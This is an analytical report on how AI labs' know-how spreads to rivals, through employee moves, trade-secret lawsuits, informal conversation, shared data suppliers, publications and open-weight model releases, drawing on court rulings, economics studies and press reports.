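In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that xAI alleged Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models. xAI accused him of taking its entire code base. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that a criminal investigation was also under way by September. Li denies wrongdoing.

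Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order within days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to give up his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. Lin separately forbade him to use or disclose that information. The work ban depended on deleting files, which could not remove what Li had learned. OpenAI withdrew its offer anyway.

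xAI sued OpenAI as well in September 2025. It said that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that Li and a colleague, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code on their way out. It also claimed that OpenAI was after something less tangible. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports xAI's argument that OpenAI was "lagging" in the reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood, and wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, which xAI had released that July. So xAI was worried about its code, but also about an insight that an engineer might explain in a recruitment talk.

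Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. In Tishler's summary of the decision, xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. Lin found no sign that OpenAI had told or encouraged Li and Fraiture to copy the code, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Tishler also notes that Li had been stopped from starting at OpenAI, which weakened xAI's case because OpenAI could hardly have used his knowledge if he never worked there.

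xAI tried again with more detail about a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without letting xAI amend it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the presentation. Asking candidates about their past projects is routine, she wrote, in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes, and xAI's theory could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

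In July xAI appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Its separate case against Li was still active in June.

The court dismissed the case before discovery, when each side has to hand over internal records, so the ruling doesn't establish whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. OpenAI says it never acquired xAI's secrets. Unless the appeal succeeds, the ruling leaves labs fairly free to ask candidates how they approached a problem, and a good answer may be useful even if it contains nothing secret.

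Apple's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns consumer hardware, not AI models, but it also began with departing staff. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking secrets to help OpenAI build devices. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple now suspects at least 11 more. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that Apple obtained OpenAI's secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. Apple denies this. The trial is due in July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

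OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, so Apple's accusations cover only a small percentage of them. The rest took what they knew with them, and nobody has sued them for it. Unlike remembering, copying files leaves traces on devices and accounts. Court records therefore probably overstate the importance of stolen files and miss most of the knowledge that moves between companies.

### From a hire to a technique

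No published study seems to have linked a particular hire to a particular technique that then appeared at the new employer. Wang and colleagues came closest, finding that companies whose AI hires came from flat or experimental employers obtained patents in quicker succession. They did not check whether the patented inventions were related to the hires' earlier work. Li and colleagues leave the link between workers' past experience and later patents and products to future research.

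Courts have sometimes had to infer from indirect evidence that former employees took knowledge to a competitor. Tishler describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and another former employee of copying its source code for a competitor called AllRide. WeRide couldn't yet inspect AllRide's code, so its expert argued that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide showed in public just ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code would need it to be. The judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction.

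The same argument would be hard to make about a frontier lab. Labs release new abilities all the time, and a fast follower may have been working on the same problem for months. Anthropic's rumoured two-week response to o1 would look at least as suspicious as AllRide's ten weeks. The evidence is also rarely as visible as a radar on a roof. Tishler points out that even the companies that build these models can't fully explain how they work, so tracing one ability to one stolen file may be impossible without access to the lab's internal records.

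Timing can also mislead because a lab that decides to invest in reinforcement learning will hire specialists in it and later release better reasoning models. To outsiders, the new staff would seem to have brought the technique, even if it was already working when they arrived. To find out whether they did bring it, a researcher would need to know when the lab first tried the technique and what the new employees contributed. That information is in the lab's experiment logs and internal messages, which the lab has good reason to keep private.

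## Testimony: conversation, shared suppliers and social ties

Conversations between people at different labs, such as former colleagues talking at a party, leave almost no records, unlike job changes and published papers. The evidence is therefore testimony. It is first-hand if the speaker saw or took part in what she describes, second-hand if she is repeating what a participant told her, and rumour if nobody can say where it started. Even first-hand accounts need care, because people who give away secrets have good reason to hide it, and people who want tighter security have reason to emphasise leaks.

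The best first-hand evidence comes from other industries, where researchers asked engineers and their managers what they shared with competitors.

### How rival steelmakers traded know-how

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at the four largest producers and at six others picked at random. All ten companies routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a rival's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel couldn't check these accounts independently, but the managers described very similar behaviour in detail.

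A typical trade began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he knew at another company. The second engineer helped if the answer was useful but not vital to his company's competitive position, and if the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later. Nobody kept accounts, but people who received help felt strongly obliged to return it.

Von Hippel explained this with a model. Suppose two rival companies each have one method that the other lacks. Let R be what a method earns a company when both have it, and ΔR the extra it earns when only that company has it. If both keep their secrets, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each earns 2R, so swapping is better for both whenever R is greater than ΔR.

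For example, suppose two companies each have a method the other lacks. A method is worth $3 million to each company if both have it, and $4 million to a company that has it exclusively. Each company then earns $4 million by keeping its method secret and $6 million by swapping. If an exclusive method is worth $8 million instead, each earns $8 million by keeping its method secret and still earns $6 million by swapping.

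A company would earn the most, 2R + ΔR, by taking its rival's method and giving nothing back, which would leave the rival with R. Trading is still worthwhile because the engineers expect to need each other again. A manager at one mill said he wouldn't let a company into his plant if it kept his people out of its own.

In the steel mills, R was usually greater than ΔR because any competent engineer could have worked out most of the know-how with some time and money. This balance can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was coming up and started again once the government had chosen a winner. Rivals had no time to solve problems independently before the bid, so exclusive knowledge was temporarily worth much more. Von Hippel thought companies might never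 want to trade know-how that came from unusual insight or a major research effort, because it could give them an advantage for years.

Engineers also made mistakes. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton on a particular shape because no other minimill could roll it. That was about half of what it cost to make a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981. The mill lost this premium when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, and its sales department was furious.

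Not every company traded know-how. Von Hippel added Quanex to his sample because other companies had mentioned it as an exception. Quanex allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from the minimills. It made specialty steel and said secrecy was normal among its competitors in that business.

### What engineers learn from former colleagues

Surveying engineers directly is useful because managers don't hear everything their engineers say. In *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters*, Dahl and Pedersen (2003) surveyed 346 people at wireless communication firms in northern Denmark. About 76% had an informal contact at another local firm, most often a former colleague. Of those with contacts, 41% reported learning something they used in their current job, but only 12%, or about 9% of the whole sample, reported receiving sensitive technical knowledge about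 new products.

Among engineers with non-compete clauses, 63% had contacts, compared with 79% of the rest. Dahl and Pedersen take this as a sign that restrictive employers succeed in limiting outside contact. It's also possible that those employers hired people who knew fewer engineers elsewhere to begin with.

Engineers in Silicon Valley had an unusually large number of former colleagues they could call for help. Saxenian's *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley* describes a community more loyal to the industry and the region than to any employer. In the 1970s, annual staff turnover at the region's small technology firms was close to 60%. Many engineers had once worked at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. Fewer than two dozen of the 400 people at a 1969 industry conference had never worked there. Former colleagues stayed in touch after joining competing companies, and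 phoned each other when they were stuck.

Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston, where companies were more secretive and did more of their work in-house. The two regions had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975, but by 1990 Silicon Valley had added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. Saxenian attributes the difference to Silicon Valley's networks. A comparison of two regions can't prove that, and California's ban on non-competes may also be part of the explanation.

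### Would AI researchers trade like steelmakers?

Researchers at frontier labs have the same kinds of ties. Many of them studied or worked together, and OpenAI, like Fairchild, has produced some of its own competitors. But a new way to train a reasoning model is worth far more than a steel mill's flatter furnace roof was.

By von Hippel's reasoning, we should expect researchers to trade small fixes but keep quiet about the insights that rivals most want. If an engineer at one lab knows how to get round a bug in widely used training software, her counterpart at another lab would probably solve it within days anyway, so her lab gains almost nothing by keeping the fix secret. A method that puts a lab months ahead is worth keeping secret. Labs also release models so often that they are nearly always in the position of an aerospace company just before a bid.

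There are two reasons to doubt that AI researchers keep quiet so reliably. An AI insight can be short enough to give away by accident, whereas passing know-how to a rival steelmaker sometimes required a plant visit or training. A researcher's interests can also differ from her employer's, since she may want to impress people at a lab where she hopes to work next. Von Hippel thought this second problem might be limited, because nobody wants to hire someone with a habit of betraying employers. Employees who own shares in their lab also have a financial reason to be careful.

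### What insiders and close observers say

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the labs were guarding their most valuable ideas very badly. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that people chatted at San Francisco parties. His description of OpenAI was presumably first-hand, but much of what he knew about other labs was probably second-hand. He also mentioned rumours about the details of labs' methods, without saying whether they were accurate. Because he was arguing for much stricter security, he had a reason to emphasise the worst.

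Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier since then, but their own research and distillation could also explain that.

He also offered a good counterexample to the idea that short secrets always leak. People at quantitative trading firms had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough. A lab protecting an insight worth billions of dollars is probably more like a trading firm than a steel mill.

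In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host that engineering podcast, described how labs' methods reach newsletters and open-source projects. When Schneider and Hauser asked how unpublished knowledge gets out, Wang replied, "honestly, just San Francisco parties." He said that people who had studied or worked together talked, and so did people who had left a lab. Outsiders then published the ideas, sometimes under new names. He said the company Upstage AI, for example, had put its own name on an idea that was already going around.

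The two hosts are close observers, but they don't work at frontier labs. They can report from experience that people talk, but their knowledge of the methods is second-hand at best. In one of the podcast's best-known episodes, the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the model for each piece of text. Shawn Wang, one of the hosts, called what outsiders knew about GPT-4's architecture "rumors and hints".

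He also said in the same interview that outsiders knew "less and less" about the big labs' work. Fanelli added that besides knowing the general idea, a company needed people who could run the algorithms on very large clusters of chips. His example was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI but whose models, he said, hadn't yet reached GPT-4's level. Anthropic later caught up, so a lack of know-how can delay a rival without stopping it.

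More recent testimony shows that researchers still have plenty of contact. AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* is an interview with an American researcher who had toured China's leading labs and met the people building their models. Lambert leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, so he and his hosts had much technical knowledge in common. His account is first-hand evidence that they met, but such visits don't show whether anyone revealed a secret.

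*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that leading researchers can post fairly freely on X about their successes and their rivals. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed prominent open letters, and more than 1,000 people backed one petition on the pace of AI development. Like Saxenian's engineers, some of these researchers evidently have loyalties beyond their employer, but signing the same letter doesn't show that they discuss their work with each other.

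### Need-to-know rules

The strongest evidence against easy leakage concerns OpenAI's secrecy about its first reasoning model, o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that only employees with clearance for the project could discuss o1 with the team building it, a practice called "information tenting". OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more strictly and sped up the changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

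All this is second-hand, since the *Financial Times* relied on several unnamed people close to OpenAI, but it fits Buck and Anders' estimate that OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for around ten months. OpenAI was developing o1 at about the time Aschenbrenner said that labs had almost no internal barriers. Either OpenAI built the barriers around o1 after he left, or his description was too sweeping.

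Fanelli and Shawn Wang had once attended a hackathon inside OpenAI's office, but by the time of their interview Fanelli joked that visitors needed a security clearance. Steelmakers also stopped plant visits when they wanted to protect a method.

OpenAI also enforces its rules. In October 2026 it fired three researchers who, it said, had handled sensitive information outside its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The matter involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), so it isn't an example of a leak to a competing lab. Still, dismissals like these probably make other employees more cautious about what they say to friends at other labs.

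The existence of a powerful model seems much harder to keep secret than the method behind it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that neither company had released. A competitor reading it would learn that more capable models were possible, but not how to build one.

### Suppliers that serve several labs

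Some people know what a lab is working on without ever having worked there. Von Hippel found that equipment suppliers who visited steel mills were expert at noticing modifications and quick to spread the news around the industry. AI labs have a similar problem with the companies that supply their training data.

Data-labelling firms hire people to write, grade or annotate examples for a model to learn from. Other suppliers build training environments, which are practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a mock office program that a model learns to operate. Both kinds of supplier can see which skills a client wants to improve and how it judges success. For instance, a supplier that received an order for thousands of worked physics solutions could guess that the client was trying to improve its model's reasoning.

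Until 2025, rival labs were willing to share a supplier. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Scale AI labelled data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence. The shares had no voting rights, but Wang and the colleagues who followed him could take what they knew about Scale's other clients to Meta.

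Google reacted most strongly. According to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict, Google was Scale's largest client and decided to leave. It had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. AI developers feared that sharing proprietary data with Scale could now expose their strategies to a rival.

OpenAI's reaction is harder to interpret, because it may have left Scale over secrecy, quality, or both. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that OpenAI cut ties with Scale within days of the Meta deal. But OpenAI said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it had started winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise. Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the company would keep working with Scale.

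These reactions show that clients thought a supplier could reveal something valuable, but they aren't evidence that Meta obtained any lab's methods through Scale. They came after Meta's deal, although Scale had already worked for competing labs for years. While Scale was independent, a leak could have helped or hurt any of its clients. After the deal, Meta stood to gain the most, and its rivals could expect little in return. Leaving Scale didn't remove the risk of leaks, since OpenAI turned increasingly to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which also finds experts for other AI companies.

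## Publication counts: papers, technical reports and talks since 2022

Papers are much easier to count than conversations, but the counts are a poor measure of what the papers contain. The complaint that AI labs have stopped publishing may mean that researchers are writing fewer AI papers, that the leading labs account for fewer of them, or that the labs reveal less about their strongest models. Researchers are posting far more AI papers than in 2022. The evidence on the leading labs' share is patchy. The labs clearly publish less detail about how their strongest models work.

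### More papers than ever

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. They collected every preprint in the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, and had a language model sort them by where the authors worked. The model agreed with human checkers on 93 of 100 test papers.

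| Where the authors worked | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic institutions only | 5,241 (42%) | 18,335 (41%) |
| Companies only | 729 (5.8%) | 2,594 (5.8%) |
| Both | 2,528 (20%) | 7,441 (17%) |
| Unknown | 4,021 (32%) | 16,462 (37%) |
| All papers | 12,520 | 44,832 |

Companies posted more than three and a half times as many papers of their own in 2025 as in 2021, but their share of the total didn't change. The share of joint papers seems to have dropped, probably because more papers ended up in the unknown row. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unknown papers from each year by hand, and 30% of the 2025 sample were joint papers, compared with 18–20% in 2021 and 2022. If we divide the unknown papers in the same proportions, joint papers make up about 26% of the total in 2021 and 28% in 2025, and company-only papers about 9% in both years. The samples of 50 are too small for us to conclude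 much from these differences.

Companies as a group haven't withdrawn from publishing. But the group includes every bank and software firm whose staff post papers, so its output could easily have grown even if a frontier lab had stopped publishing. Part of the growth may also come from people using language models to write papers faster.

Academics and company staff who write papers together can also pass on know-how that the papers leave out. Maganur and Kejriwal compared the actual share of these joint papers with the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked for companies, a random team of four would be all academics 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and all company staff 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), so about 59% of such teams would be mixed. The actual share was well below the expected share in all the main subfields. Random teaming is a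 demanding benchmark, since most people write with their own colleagues, but the gap does suggest that a lot of company research happens without academics.

### What the startups publish

In July 2026 a Stanford team including John Ioannidis, who studies how scientists do research, posted a preprint about 317 AI startups worth more than $1 billion each. 网易's *全球317家AI独角兽调查* (2026) ("A survey of 317 AI unicorns worldwide") summarises the preprint and the news article about it in *Science*. More than half of the startups had never led a paper that met the study's criteria. In 2025 the startups took part in 950 of the more than 900,000 AI papers worldwide, or about one in a thousand. Ioannidis found it a strange paradox that an industry that claims to be reshaping science has produced so little scientific literature.

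The startups are publishing more papers: they led 18 in 2016 and 534 in 2025, and the number they joined as partners rose from 5 to 416. The figure of one in a thousand is also less damning than it sounds, because it compares 317 companies with every AI researcher in the world.

The sample is poorly suited to showing what frontier labs disclose. It leaves out Google and Meta, which aren't startups, and it doesn't count the blog posts and technical reports in which labs now describe much of their work. Many of the 317 companies presumably sell products built on AI and never had a method to publish. Nearly two-thirds of the 40 Chinese startups in the sample had published, compared with fewer than half of the 209 American ones.

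OpenAI received nearly 40% of the group's citations, followed by the Chinese image-recognition company Megvii and by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. This shows how much other researchers used OpenAI's papers, but not that OpenAI still publishes freely, because citations build up over years and an influential paper from 2020 is still being cited. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts 166 AI articles from OpenAI between 2015 and 2025. Among the organisations it tracks, OpenAI ranks 70th by number of articles and first by citations per article, with an average of about 1,326. The Observatory also reports that OpenAI's output shrank by 11% over a period starting in 2020.

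The 11% fall understates the drop in OpenAI's papers per researcher, because the company was hiring fast. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate by Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, a team is 7.6 times its original size after three years. Even if OpenAI had published as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, the number per researcher would have fallen by about 87%.

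### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its number of layers and the proportion of training text drawn from each source. A competitor with enough chips and engineers could use it as a rough plan. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 of about 100 pages that gave none of these details. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it built the dataset.

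Google made the same change at almost the same time. Its 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's parameter count, 540 billion, but its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 omitted the model's size and architectural details. Each of these four documents counts as one publication.

The GPT-4 report still contained information a rival could use. OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from trial models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. This was valuable to any company unsure whether small experiments could guide a very expensive training run. The safety section also described how OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade answers against written rules, such as whether a refusal was in the right style, and used the grades as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. A rival could copy the idea from that description but would have to find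 the right settings itself.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. But the researchers changed both the criteria and the mix of companies in 2025, so the drop doesn't show that companies became 18 points more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the change in companies can't explain. Tougher criteria could explain some of it, but Meta lost 11 points more than the average, so it probably did become less open.

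The index also covers more than the knowledge that would help a competitor. A company can gain points by describing its usage policies or how it monitors the effects of its models, which would do little to help a rival train one. A single sentence about a training method could help a rival a great deal but hardly affect the score.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. According to Nolan, the embargo applied to some strategically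 sensitive work on generative AI, and the rules particularly affected papers that might expose product weaknesses or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

The best open-weight models can be as little as two months behind the frontier, so a paper embargoed for six months could easily come out after followers had matched its result. A follower that had reached the same score by another route might still learn a more efficient one from the paper. But a lab that had spent those six months running its own experiments on the problem couldn't recover the time.

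The review process may matter more than the embargo, which only delays papers. A reviewer can block a paper, and a researcher who expects objections may not write it at all. Papers about a product's weaknesses are also unusually useful to competitors, who rarely learn about each other's failures. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many papers the rules have stopped.

The policy may have hurt DeepMind's recruitment. According to Zeki's figures, as reported by Nolan, about 12 researchers and engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two did in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Current and former staff blamed several causes, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. Of those who left in the past year,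 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which are no more open about their best models, so publishing was probably not their main concern.

### Researchers who change sector

Publishing can fall at a lab without an embargo, because researchers tend to write fewer papers once they work for a company. Ufuk Akcigit, who co-wrote the model of firms hiding dead ends, studied this with Chikis and other colleagues in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US Census data on their employers. The top 1% of company scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001.

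*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the University of Chicago's summary of the study, reports that after a permanent move from academia to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish any. They also obtained 530% more patents. That must be an increase from a very low base, since they became only 6 percentage points more likely to patent anything.

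These figures describe what happens when people move, and most of the period they cover came before ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence that any lab became more secretive after 2022. The young researchers who accounted for the rise in moves went mainly to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, and to firms in professional services and information. The patent result may therefore apply more to Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

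Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science a year. The AI loss is only about 2% of the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal counted for 2025, but it is probably worse than that sounds, because top firms hire from among the more successful researchers.

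*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* also finds that these researchers' papers tend to be less novel and have less impact after they move to industry. Companies may steer them towards more routine work, or they may be doing work as original as before while their employers keep the best of it unpublished. Other labs would have hidden results to rediscover only in the second case, and we can't tell from publication data which explanation is right.

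### Why labs still publish

Labs use papers to find staff. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance made an author 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to join a top firm over the next one to three years. Labs also attract staff by publishing, since good researchers want to work somewhere they have heard of. DeepMind built much of its reputation by publishing its work on AlphaFold and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go.

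Labs have less to lose by sharing safety research. A lab loses few customers if a competitor's model becomes safer, and it may benefit if the competitor avoids an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. In von Hippel's terms, keeping this knowledge exclusive adds little, so sharing it makes sense. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classes 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this kind of work than any major American university.

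Safety research is hard to publish without also revealing something about how to make systems more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgements of its behaviour, largely with safety in mind. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. Anthropic's policy is to publish safety findings and withhold capabilities findings, so someone has to decide case by case where to draw the line between them.

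Sometimes a lab wants its rivals to adopt its work. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Anthropic benefits because more tools work with its own models as more companies use the standard.

All this makes published papers a biased sample of what the labs know. We should expect them to contain plenty about evaluation, safety and shared standards, and much less about data recipes or how to keep a large reinforcement learning run stable.

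### What a rival can still read

Papers and conference talks are freely available, but using them can be expensive. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more") describes an attempt to reproduce the 168 papers, the top 0.7% of submissions, selected for talks in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, completed 105 replications and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. The median replication cost about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

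Many of the replications failed because of missing files, broken software or public models that were no longer online. The claims may still be true, but a reader can't simply take the method and use it. Arrow's idea that passing on a finished method might cost almost nothing looks optimistic here, even when authors try to be open.

The OpenAI researcher in the article's title complained of exaggeration and fabrication at the top conferences, and 机器之心 notes that people at frontier labs can rely on internal resources instead. Yet labs still treat conference papers as a core credential when they hire. If frontier researchers do ignore the public literature, a fall in publishing would hurt academics and smaller companies more than it would hurt OpenAI's main competitors. But one researcher's remark is weak evidence that they ignore it, and if they do, the reason may be that rival labs no longer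 put their best methods in conference papers.

Talks by well-known researchers can convey their judgment about where the field is going. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year to start his own lab, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training in its current form would end because the supply of internet text had stopped growing. He gave no method for replacing it, but his opinion was still useful to labs deciding how to allocate their next year of experiment compute, because he had run OpenAI's research. However, OpenAI's closest rivals already had a stronger hint from o1, which OpenAI had released three months earlier.

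OpenAI's blog post announcing o1 included charts in which the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. The compute axes had no numbers, and OpenAI didn't explain the training method. Competitors could still learn that both uses of compute improved accuracy and that the gains hadn't obviously levelled off.

Rivals also learn from system cards, the documents in which labs report safety tests of a new model. The cards describe what the model can do and where it fails, often in more detail than the marketing does. Occasionally they explain how the lab fixed a problem, as with GPT-4's graded refusals.

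Patents describe methods more explicitly but appear much later. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, by which time a frontier lab has usually replaced its models several times. An application can still show what a company was working on.

Paying customers can also get a rough idea of how much computing a model needs from its price and speed. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) sent carefully chosen queries to OpenAI's public interface and recovered the exact width of several models, including the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT. Width is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each fragment of text. For two smaller models, they extracted the whole final layer for less than $20. Several of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so employees of one frontier lab had measured something that another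 had chosen not to publish. OpenAI then changed its interface to make the method harder to use.

### How far "decline" is the right word

Publishing about the training methods behind the strongest American models has declined, and "decline" may be too mild a word. Comparing the GPT-3 paper with the GPT-4 report shows this better than any of the counts. Publishing has not declined in AI research in general, or among companies in general.

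There is not yet enough evidence to say that the leading labs' total output has declined. Showing a decline would require a count of each lab's papers before and after 2022 that includes reports published only on company websites and separates papers on how to train a better model from those on safety or evaluation. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The closest evidence is the drop at OpenAI, but that figure covers only one lab and counts a paper that reveals a training method the same as one that describes a new test.

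Some of the detail that American labs dropped from their reports now also appears in Chinese ones, because labs such as DeepSeek often publish long accounts of their methods alongside their open-weight models.

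## Released models: what rivals learn from open weights

When a company releases a model's weights, its rivals get every parameter and the main facts about the architecture, such as the number of layers, because nobody could run the model without them. Rivals learn how the company trained the model only if it publishes a report that explains this, and they hardly ever get the training data.

In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The follow-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came with a launch post instead of a technical report, as Maier noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot's post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Rivals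 can download the model, but they have to work out for themselves which tasks Moonshot used and how it scored the answers.

Alibaba did the reverse with Qwen4-Max, its November 2026 flagship, withholding the weights but describing the architecture. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the model's size (2.4 trillion parameters, with 71 billion active at a time) and the techniques that make processing long prompts more efficient. A rival could try the same design but couldn't inspect the weights to check the description.

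Even detailed reports tend to describe training data without releasing it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how DeepSeek gathered 120 billion tokens (fragments of text) from mathematical web pages. The researchers trained a simple classifier on pages already known to be mathematical, used it to search a public archive of the web, and repeated the process with better examples until they found almost nothing new. DeepSeek released the model but not the dataset, so a rival would have to rebuild the dataset from the paper's description.

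The same paper reports that training on arXiv papers, a common practice at the time, brought no notable improvement on any of DeepSeek's mathematics tests. Companies usually keep such negative results to themselves. This one could save a rival some experiments, although DeepSeek tested only small models, so a cautious lab might want to check it on a larger one.

### Inspecting, running and retraining a model

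Anyone with a model's weights can measure what happens inside it as it runs. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) corrupted single tokens in a text and traced the effect on a DeepSeek-style model's compressed memory of what it had read. Most of the disturbance stayed within three tokens of the corrupted one. Customers of a closed model can't run this experiment because they see only the text it produces.

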